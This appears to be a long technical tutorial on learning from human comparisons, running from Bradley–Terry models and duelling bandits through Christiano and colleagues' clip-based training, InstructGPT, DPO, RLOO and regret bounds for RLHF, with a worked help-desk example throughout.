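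A link function based on the normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, predicts 78.2%, so a few hundred comparisons wouldn't show which model is right. The two models differ more when preferences are nearly unanimous. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the logistic link predicts that C will beat A about once in 10,000 comparisons, and the normal link predicts about once in 600,000.

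Both models estimate the size of a difference from how often raters disagree, so they can overestimate differences that are obvious but unimportant. If reply A has one fewer typo than an otherwise identical reply, 99% of raters might prefer it. The Bradley–Terry difference is then ln 99 ≈ 4.6, about eleven times as large as the difference between a quick fix and a repair when raters split 60 to 40 between them.

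### When no reward explains the choices

Suppose a third of the raters rank the replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward should be ln 2 ≈ 0.693 above B's, B's the same amount above C's, and C's the same amount above A's, which would put A's reward 2.08 above itself. No other link function helps, because A's reward would still have to be higher than itself.

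If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every reply the same reward and so predicts 50% for each pair. If they never compare A with C, the fit matches the other two pairs exactly but predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do.

Without a reward, it is less clear which reply is best. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, discuss several definitions:

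| Winner | Definition | Does it always exist? | In the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | No | None |
| Borda | Has the best average chance against a randomly chosen option | Yes, possibly with ties | All three tie |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | Yes, possibly with ties | All three tie |
| Von Neumann | A random choice with at least a 50% chance against every option | Yes | Each reply a third of the time |

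A Condorcet winner exists whenever the options have a true order with a single best one, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model when one option has a higher reward than all the others. The von Neumann winner is a strategy for a game in which two players each choose a reply and the rater's preferred reply wins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a way of choosing at random that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other player does, and this is the von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the strategy is to choose it every time.

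The definitions can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average chance of winning is 60% and B's is (40% + 90%)/2 = 65%, so B is the Borda winner. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons also gives B the highest reward, because it then ranks options by their total wins. Adding two copies of A would make A the Borda winner, with an average of 55% against B's 52.5%. Dudík and colleagues object to the Borda and Copeland winners because copies can change the result, and a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. Copies don't affect the von Neumann winner in this way.

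In one example with five options, the fourth is both the Borda and the Copeland winner, yet the first option beats it 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner picks each of the first three options with equal probability and never picks the fourth.

Dudík and colleagues also estimated how often a Condorcet winner exists, using 136 simple search rankings from a Microsoft dataset and simulated clicks. The probability that one existed dropped rapidly as they compared more rankings at once. In over a million sets of rankings, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five rankings, and usually consisted of one or three. The figures might be different with real users.

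Later algorithms made weaker assumptions than Interleaved Filter. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes Beat the Mean, which allows A's margin over C to be smaller than B's margin over C by a factor of up to γ. Its regret bound grows with γ⁷. In the example with the 90% preference, γ is 4 and γ⁷ is 16,384, so the bound is too loose to be much use in practice. RUCB adapts the confidence bounds of UCB1 to pairs and assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Its regret is of order K² + K × ln T, with constants that depend on the margins.

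Dudík and colleagues also removed the need for a Condorcet winner by having two copies of a bandit algorithm play against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options to compare, and the copy whose option wins gets the reward. The rewards don't have a fixed distribution because the opponent is also learning. Dudík and colleagues therefore used Exp4.P, an algorithm for adversarial rewards that also handles contexts. With N possible policies, the regret is of order √(K × T × ln N), but the computing time grows in proportion to N.

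### From single choices to trajectories

In a duelling bandit, each comparison concerns a single choice. Early work on preference-based reinforcement learning extended comparisons to trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions. At the help desk, a rater might read two customers' files, each covering three monthly contacts, and mark the one that went better. This makes credit assignment harder, because one judgement covers all three replies in a file.

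Early methods kept the problem manageable by restricting the form of the reward. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour and his co-authors (2012, 2014) assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. For the help desk, these might be the number of repeated complaints and the amount refunded, so the comparisons would only need to determine two weights. The tasks Akrour and his co-authors used were small, and the continuous ones had at most four degrees of freedom. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used short segments instead of whole trajectories, but they generated the answers from their own statistical model, so their experiments didn't test how well the method works with real people.

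Other researchers had a person give feedback throughout training. This is impractical for Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of play to learn.

### How Christiano and colleagues trained agents from clips

Christiano and colleagues combined short segments with deep reinforcement learning. Their method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward predictor, through three processes that run at the same time:

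1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The software selects pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a rater.
3. The predictor learns from the rater's answers, and its new predictions replace the old ones as the policy's reward.

The rater can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the pair if the rater can't tell.

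To predict which of two clips a rater will choose, the method adds up the predicted rewards for the steps in each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two sums. Atari clips have 25 steps. If the predicted reward averages 0.10 per step in one clip and 0.06 in the other, the sums are 2.5 and 1.5, and the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance. The method also assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to 71%. Without this allowance, if the sums differed by 10, the clip with the lower sum would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and the predictor would have to change a lot to fit one careless click on it. With the allowance, the chance never falls below 5%.

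The predictor was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the raters' answers, and the reward was the average of their normalised outputs. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed raters the ones on which the three networks disagreed most. The aim was to make each answer more informative, but in some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

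The policy's reward isn't stationary, because it changes whenever training updates the predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards before.

### Results with robots and Atari games

The first experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and the seven Atari games on which Mnih and colleagues had tested DQN. The policy never received the true reward, and a black rectangle covered the score in the games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. As a baseline, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

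On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the predictor also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were better. The raters had instructions to prefer clips of Ant standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

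The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Agents trained on simulated answers came close to those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong but never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers failed to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but raters rewarded any progress towards doing so. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

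Each comparison involves two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one run cost about $25.

The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. An agent in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well the training would have worked with contractors' comparisons.

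Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, even when simulated raters gave the exact total reward of each clip. This is probably because the rewards varied a lot in size, which makes them hard to predict. On Atari, where the method used only the sign of the reward, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

### Why the comparisons had to continue during training

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and then left the predictor unchanged, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

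The early clips come from a policy that plays almost at random, and as the policy improves, it reaches situations the predictor has never seen. In Pong, the early clips may have contained many missed balls and few winning shots, which would explain why the predictor learned only part of the reward. Similarly, if all the help desk's early replies were rude, raters' choices would teach the predictor to value politeness, and the software might then learn to send polite replies that don't solve anything.

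The full method therefore kept collecting comparisons throughout training, although less and less often. In the Atari experiments, it collected the first 500 comparisons from a random policy and later learned only from the latest 3,000, so that those from new situations had enough influence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training rather than once beforehand. In an ordinary bandit or MDP, by contrast, the reward for an action is correct even if the learner has never tried it.

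### What the method assumed

The method made several assumptions about raters and rewards:

- All answers come from one consistent rater. In fact, several contractors could work on the same run, and Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between them as a possible reason for the weaker Atari results. If contractors' preferences formed a cycle, no predictor could fit them.
- Apart from the 10% of random answers, raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. They are frequent when two clips are similar in reward and rare when they are far apart.
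- A clip is worth the sum of the rewards for its steps, so their order doesn't matter. A rater who cares most about how a conversation ends would prefer a customer who goes from angry to satisfied over one who goes from satisfied to angry, but the model predicts a tie if the same two rewards occur in the opposite order.
- The rater can see everything that matters. The original robot tasks penalised strong motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because the forces weren't visible in the clips.

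The instructions told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent got there. If raters follow them, the predictor learns immediate rewards and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out the later consequences. At the help desk, a rater would then prefer the quick fix when it pleases the customer, and the algorithm would have to learn that the quick fix brings the customer back next month. If the rater instead prefers the repair because it prevents another complaint, the predicted reward already includes that benefit, and the algorithm counts it a second time when no complaint follows.

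The unknown constant in the rewards can also matter when actions have later consequences. In the earlier example where reply A drives the customer away for good, always sending B was worth 5 and sending A was worth 0.6. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each contact doesn't change how single replies compare, but it makes always sending B worth −5 and sending A worth −0.4, so the software should now send A at the first contact, even though that loses the customer.

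Christiano and colleagues' agents didn't have this problem because their episodes couldn't end early, so adding a constant to the reward changed every policy's return by the same amount. The researchers had removed early endings for a different reason. An episode that stops when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted the agent to learn about the task only from the raters.

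These agents also started from random policies, so raters first compared clips of aimless behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) instead started with a policy that imitated expert players, then improved it with a reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. An agent that only imitates can't play much better than the people it copies. Comparisons can help it improve further because raters can recognise better play even if they can't produce it.

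## 2019 to 2025: fine-tuning language models on human preferences

A pretrained language model already writes fluent text, so its raters, unlike those of Christiano and colleagues, have something worth comparing from the start.

Researchers in machine translation had already treated text as a bandit problem, because a user who rates one translation of a sentence gives no feedback on the translations the software didn't show. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of treating a complete text as a single action to two groups working on translation in 2017, led by Kreutzer and by Nguyen. Nguyen's group simulated human ratings by distorting scores from BLEU, an automatic measure of how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

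### From style experiments to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million adjustable weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and a rater picks the best one.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.
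3. PPO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty.
4. On some tasks, raters go on comparing the policy's latest responses, and the software retrains the reward model from time to time.

With four options, the Bradley–Terry probability that the rater chooses a given response becomes e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. A response with a reward of 1 has a 48% chance of being chosen when the other three have rewards of 0.

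For a prompt x and a response y, the reward that PPO maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty has several purposes. It keeps the policy from always giving the same response, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model learned. In the style experiments it also kept the text coherent, because raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful, or vividly descriptive.

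Five thousand comparisons were enough to train language models to continue text with positive sentiment or vivid description. Raters preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on description. Continuing to collect comparisons during training made no difference for these tasks, but it did for summaries. For about 65% of texts, raters preferred the model trained this way to one whose 60,000 comparisons were all between the original model's summaries. The summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the text, partly because raters could check copied sentences quickly.

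Collecting comparisons during training also caused practical problems. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole training run, and bad raters had often done damage before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then repeating the process.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied preference-based fine-tuning to summaries of Reddit posts. The model first learned to imitate summaries that people had written, and this supervised model became both the starting point for fine-tuning and the reference policy. Raters preferred the summaries of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated people.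 Part of the advantage came from the fine-tuned models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their score by about five points.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request. The result was InstructGPT, a set of models based on OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and comparisons, and each stage had its own prompts:

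| Stage | Prompts | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 13,000 | A good response to each prompt |
| Training the reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Training the policy with PPO | 31,000 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These comparisons are not independent, since the same response appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through it, so they processed all the comparisons for each prompt together.

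Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest, with 1.3 billion weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. But despite the KL penalty, training also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Mixing in further training on ordinary text greatly reduced these declines. Keeping a model close to the reference policy on customers' prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that it keeps its abilities on other tasks.

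Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the supervised models, and the rest from policies already trained with PPO. Christiano and colleagues had found that agents did poorly when all the comparisons came at the start of training. The language-model pipeline could collect most of them early because the first responses were already sensible and the penalty discouraged the policy from moving to responses that no rater had judged.

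### One action or many

Ouyang and colleagues describe their setting as a "bandit environment", with one response per episode. Yet PPO, as they used it, estimates a value after every token and charges the KL penalty token by token, as if each token were a separate action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this a contradiction. Both descriptions are valid, however:

| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
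|---|---|---|
| What the policy receives | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | The whole response | The next token |
| Transition | None | The token joins the text, with certainty |
| Reward model's score | For the response | For the last token, with 0 for all others |
| Horizon | One | The number of tokens |

The token-level MDP is unusually easy. The transitions are known and deterministic, the learner sees the entire state, and the Markov property holds because the state includes everything written so far. The software can also return to any unfinished response and try a different continuation, as Go-Explore did with saved game positions.

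A policy has the same expected return whether the whole reply is treated as one action or each token is treated as a separate action. Suppose a reply has three tokens, to which the help desk's model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, while the reference policy assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole reply has a probability of 0.18 under the model and 0.09 under the reference policy, so the penalty is β × ln 2. The penalties for the individual tokens are β times ln 1, ln 2 and ln 1, which add up to the same amount. Choosing one token at a time can also produce any distribution over whole replies, if each token has the right conditional probability. Since the possible policies and their returns are the same in both cases, so is the best policy.

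The token-level and bandit views of a reply are equivalent only if later rewards count in full. Ziegler's and Stiennon's groups both used a discount factor of 1, which meets this condition. With a factor of 0.99, a 100-token reply would keep only about 37% of its score, so the token-level learner, unlike the bandit learner, would favour short replies.

Both descriptions leave out the customer's next complaint. In the token-level MDP, actions change the state, but the state is only the text of one reply. If a quick fix leaves the wrong tariff in place, the consequences come after the episode ends and affect the reward only if the rater took them into account.

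A learner that treats a whole reply as one action can use different information from one that treats each token as an action. Suppose a 50-token reply succeeds or fails depending on whether one word is "credit" or "repair". The whole-reply learner multiplies the updates for all 50 tokens by the same score. The updates for the 49 irrelevant tokens average out over many replies, but until then they add noise. If the token-level learner had accurate values for unfinished replies, its estimate of the score would change only at the decisive word, which would solve the credit assignment problem. But another network has to learn those values, and its errors can cause wrong updates to the policy.

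### The best policy under a KL penalty

In an ordinary bandit, the best policy always chooses the best arm. With a KL penalty, the best policy is a mixture:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues already gave this formula in 2019, without the derivation, which is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

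r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x).

Substituting this into the penalised reward and averaging over the responses of any policy π gives

expected penalised reward = β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose the help desk's reference policy sends reply A 20% of the time and B 80%. Raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons, so A's reward is 0.405 higher than B's, and we can set A's reward to 0.405 and B's to 0. With β = 0.2, A's weight is 0.2 × e^(0.405/0.2) ≈ 1.52 and B's is 0.8. The best policy therefore sends A with probability 1.52/2.32 ≈ 65.5%.

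At this mixture, the penalty for A is 0.2 × ln(0.655/0.2) ≈ 0.237, which leaves a penalised reward of 0.168. B is now rarer than in the reference policy, so its penalty is negative, and its penalised reward is also 0.168. Because the two are equal, sending either reply more often would gain nothing. A policy that always sent A would earn 0.405 − 0.2 × ln 5 ≈ 0.084, hardly more than the 0.081 the reference policy earns without any training.

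The strength of the penalty has a large influence on the result:

| β | Share of A in the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |

The reference policy also affects the result. If it sent each reply half the time, the best policy at β = 0.2 would send A 88% of the time instead of 65.5%, even though the raters' preferences were the same. The final policy is a compromise between what raters prefer and what the model did before, and the developers set the balance by choosing β.

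The unknown constant in Bradley–Terry rewards does not affect the best policy here, although it could change which policy was best when customers left for good. Adding 1 to both rewards multiplies both weights by e^5, and dividing by Z cancels this factor.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, so the formula alone doesn't make PPO unnecessary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible 24-token continuations, the length used in the style experiments, has 113 digits. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many responses from the reference policy and weighting them by e^(r/β). After training on two million responses, PPO's reward was still clearly below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

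### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the formula without computing Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β × ln Z(x), so it cancels, leaving

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β × ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))),

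where σ is the logistic function. The language model's own probabilities now predict the raters' choices. In the example, the two terms are 0.237 and −0.168, their difference is 0.405, and the predicted probability is 60%, as it should be.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the comparisons. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write any responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF with reinforcement learning.

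Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. If the model predicts that A wins with probability p, each win for A (60% of comparisons) raises the probability of sending A in proportion to 1 − p, and each loss (40%) lowers it in proportion to p. These effects balance when 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.4 × p, which means p = 0.6, and at that point the help desk sends A 65.5% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

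"Direct Preference Optimization" proved that, under mild assumptions, its method can represent the preferences of any Bradley–Terry reward. With unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, the method would therefore reach the same optimum as RLHF. With the limited datasets available in practice, it has two weaknesses.

If all the raters prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the ratio between A and B grows, whatever the value of β. Such agreement can easily happen when only one rater has judged a pair. A separate reward model has the same weakness in principle, since its estimate of the difference could also grow without limit. But developers can stop training it early and then apply the KL penalty to a finite score.

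The loss also leaves out responses that no one compared. Suppose the reference policy sends A 10% of the time, B 40% and other replies 50%. A policy that sends A 32.7%, B 17.3% and the others 50% fits the raters' choices perfectly. A policy that sends A 2%, B about 1% and the others 97% fits them equally well, because the ratio of A to B is the same. During PPO training, the policy would produce some of those other replies and the reward model would score them, although possibly wrongly. *From r to Q* reports that the rewards implied by a DPO model's probabilities can decline during training, and attributes this to the choice of reference policy.

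Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion weights. In a task where a program scored how positive a film review was, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference policy. This held even when PPO trained on the true score, so the difference must come from how well PPO optimised rather than from errors in its reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO. Human raters who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. In the dialogue test, the only PPO model available came from a public source and never did better than its base model, so that test is weak evidence about PPO.

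### REINFORCE against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues agreed that PPO was needlessly complicated but thought reinforcement learning was worth keeping. PPO's clipping guards against destructive updates, which are common when a network starts from random weights. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less erratic. They found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it did no harm.

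"Back to Basics" replaced PPO with REINFORCE and treated the whole response as one action. Its best method was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. Suppose four replies to a complaint score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The best reply has an advantage of 0.53, because the other three average 0.37. The remaining advantages are 0, −0.13 and −0.4. The method needs no value network, because the other replies provide the baseline. A help desk couldn't do this with live customers, who each get one reply, but a reward model can score many replies to the same complaint. GRPO, which later became popular for training with automatic checks, similarly compares responses within a group.

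The experiments used two language models with about seven billion weights, Pythia and Llama, on Reddit summaries and on a dataset of conversations with an assistant. GPT-4 judged how often each method's output beat a reference response:

| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | Response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
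| RLOO, two responses | Response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, average reward as baseline | Response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | Response | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Ahmadian and colleagues' main claim is that basic REINFORCE beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points. Here REINFORCE means the token-level policy gradient, for which the figures in their table give a range of 2.8 to 20.3. Both methods in this comparison treat each token as an action, so the result isn't evidence for treating the whole response as one action. Comparing the two versions of REINFORCE does test this, and the whole-response version leads by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points.

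A small difference is to be expected, because when the score arrives only at the end, every token's update uses nearly the same return in both versions. They differ mainly in the baseline, which in the token-level version is a learned value for the text so far. Subtracting this baseline doesn't bias the updates, even if the values are inaccurate. PPO usually also bootstraps, replacing part of the actual return with the value network's estimate, which reduces noise but introduces bias. When Ahmadian and colleagues increased PPO's reliance on these estimates, the reward it achieved fell steadily. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against bootstrapping in RLHF than against dividing a response into tokens.

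The gap of 20.3 points also calls for caution because PPO's responses in the Llama experiments averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 39 for the token-level policy gradient and 104 for DPO. Such short answers suggest that this PPO run went wrong in some way that better settings might have avoided. RLOO's lead over plain REINFORCE is more consistent, but it may partly reflect the extra responses RLOO draws for each prompt. DPO beat PPO on Reddit summaries by four points in Rafailov's tests but lost by one in Ahmadian's. The models and settings were different, and neither gap is large enough to settle which method is better in general.

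### Rewards for single tokens

*From r to Q* makes the case for the token-level description. Its main result is that DPO, which Rafailov's group had derived as a bandit method, also follows from the token-level MDP. The derivation uses a version of the Bellman equation with the KL penalty built in. Before a choice, the value of a state is

V = β × ln(sum over tokens of π_ref(token) × e^(V after the token / β)),

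provided that the only reward comes at the end. The best policy then satisfies

β × ln(π*(token) / π_ref(token)) = V after the token − V before it.

Summing the right-hand side over a whole reply cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final score minus the value of the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels when the replies are compared, which gives DPO's formula again.

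Suppose the help desk's replies differ in only one word, "credit" for A and "repair" for B. Before this word, the value is β × ln Z ≈ 0.168. It rises by 0.237 to 0.405 after "credit" and falls by 0.168 to 0 after "repair". These changes match the numbers for the two complete replies. All the other words leave the value unchanged, so they score zero. A DPO model that has learned the best policy therefore contains a score for every token, although raters judged only complete replies.

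However, the comparisons don't guarantee that a model will find this solution. They determine differences between whole replies, and with limited data a model can match those differences while giving credit to the wrong words. For example, if most replies that begin with an apology are also better in other ways, the model may credit the apology for those other improvements. *From r to Q* claims only that DPO performs some credit assignment. It also found that searching for high-probability responses by keeping several promising partial responses at each step improved a DPO model's output.

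Reinforced Token Optimization, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, first trains a model with DPO, then gives PPO these token scores as rewards for individual tokens. PPO therefore receives feedback throughout a response rather than only at the end. This is consistent with the findings of Ahmadian and colleagues, who studied only rewards for complete responses and list intermediate rewards as untested. Dividing a response into actions offers little when they all share one score, but it can help when a method has useful information about individual tokens.

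### Why the penalty reduces the need to explore

None of the methods above adds an exploration bonus like UCB1's. They draw responses from the current policy and learn from those. This would be risky in an ordinary bandit problem, where a greedy learner can get stuck on the worse reply.

The KL penalty changes this because it keeps the best policy random. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies or divides the reference probability of any response by at most e^(1/β). The same limit applies to the policy that looks best under mistaken estimates. Suppose the reference policy sends A and B equally often, and the software wrongly estimates a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the software still sends A to 27% of customers and soon corrects its mistake from their reactions.

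Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned this into a theorem. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy.
2. Ask a rater which is better.
3. Find the reward function that best fits all the comparisons so far.
4. Take the best policy for that reward function, including the KL penalty, as the new policy.

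The regret after T rounds, relative to the best policy under the penalty, is at most of order

e^(1/β) × d × ln(N × T/δ).

N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d measures how long new comparisons can keep producing results the learner did not predict. Earlier algorithms with the same logarithmic growth in T added bonuses for uncertain responses, and these bonuses take a lot of computation for anything as large as a language model.

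The regret grows so slowly because small errors in the estimated reward cause very small losses. In the example with β = 0.2, the loss from an imperfect policy is 0.2 × KL(π‖π*). If the software overestimates A's advantage by 0.1, it sends A 76% of the time instead of 65.5% and loses about 0.005 per complaint. If it overestimates the advantage by 0.05, it loses about 0.0013. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, which typically shrinks like 1/t after t comparisons, so the total regret grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, or about ln T. In an ordinary bandit, even a tiny error can make the learner choose the wrong arm and lose the full difference in reward between the arms.

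Wu and colleagues proved a similar bound for raters whose choices don't fit any reward function. In that case, the target is a KL-penalized version of the von Neumann winner.

Only the first of the two responses is chosen greedily. The second always comes from the reference policy, so the algorithm keeps collecting new comparisons across the responses that policy tends to write, however small its uncertainty becomes. The regret doesn't count the quality of the second response, which is reasonable when paid raters read it but would be misleading if customers received it.

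The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- Each prompt is an independent draw and needs only one response, so actions have no later consequences.
- The true reward function is among those the learner considers.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The learner finds the best-fitting reward and the best policy exactly in every round, which PPO does not.

The most serious limitation is the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, 148 for β = 0.2 and about 485 million for β = 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and their rewards varied over a wider range than 0 to 1, so the guarantee would be useless for their experiments. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, as UCB1 does, but Wu and colleagues' simulations had only six possible responses and β = 1, where the factor hardly matters. Even there, the versions with exploration bonuses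 had slightly lower regret.

The case for deliberate exploration is strongest when the reference policy almost never writes the best response. Suppose a third reply, C, has a reward of 1 while A and B have 0, but the reference policy writes C only once in a million complaints. With β = 0.2, the best policy under the penalty would send C only about once in 6,700 complaints, so a help desk that never discovers C has almost no regret. With β = 0.05, the best policy would send C 99.8% of the time. A greedy learner with no reason to expect a high reward from C would have to wait for the reference policy to write it by chance, and a million comparisons is more than any of these projects collected.

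## 2023 to 2026: what comparisons reveal about what people want

Comparisons contain less information than rewards, but Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that this loss need not make learning much harder. A learner that receives only comparisons can find a nearly optimal policy with no more episodes than one that receives rewards, provided that:

- a true reward exists and is among the reward functions the learner considers
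- the learner knows the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred
- the link function is nowhere flat, so its slope is at least some number α above zero for every difference that can occur
- the reinforcement learning algorithm still works when its rewards contain small errors

Their method, the preference-to-reward interface, lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run on comparisons. It first records one episode from a random policy as a fixed point of comparison. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward for a new episode, the interface does the following:

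1. It checks the reward functions that still fit the raters' answers. If they nearly agree on how much better the new episode is than the fixed one, it returns that difference as the reward and asks nobody.
2. Otherwise it has raters compare the two episodes many times and uses the link function to convert the share of wins into a difference.
3. It returns this difference and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

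Every reward is therefore off by the same unknown constant. This does no harm here because all episodes have the same length.

The interface requests comparisons from raters only when the remaining reward functions disagree, so the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes the algorithm needs, though it can still be large. When raters judge single replies and the learner uses a table, the proven bounds are of order H³ × S × A/ε² episodes and H² × S² × A²/(α² × ε²) comparisons, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best return and α is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function. For a help desk with ten states (S), two replies (A), three contacts per customer (H) and ε = 0.1, the bounds give 54,000 episodes and 360,000/α² comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The slope is never above 1/4, so the bound on comparisons is at least 5.76 million.

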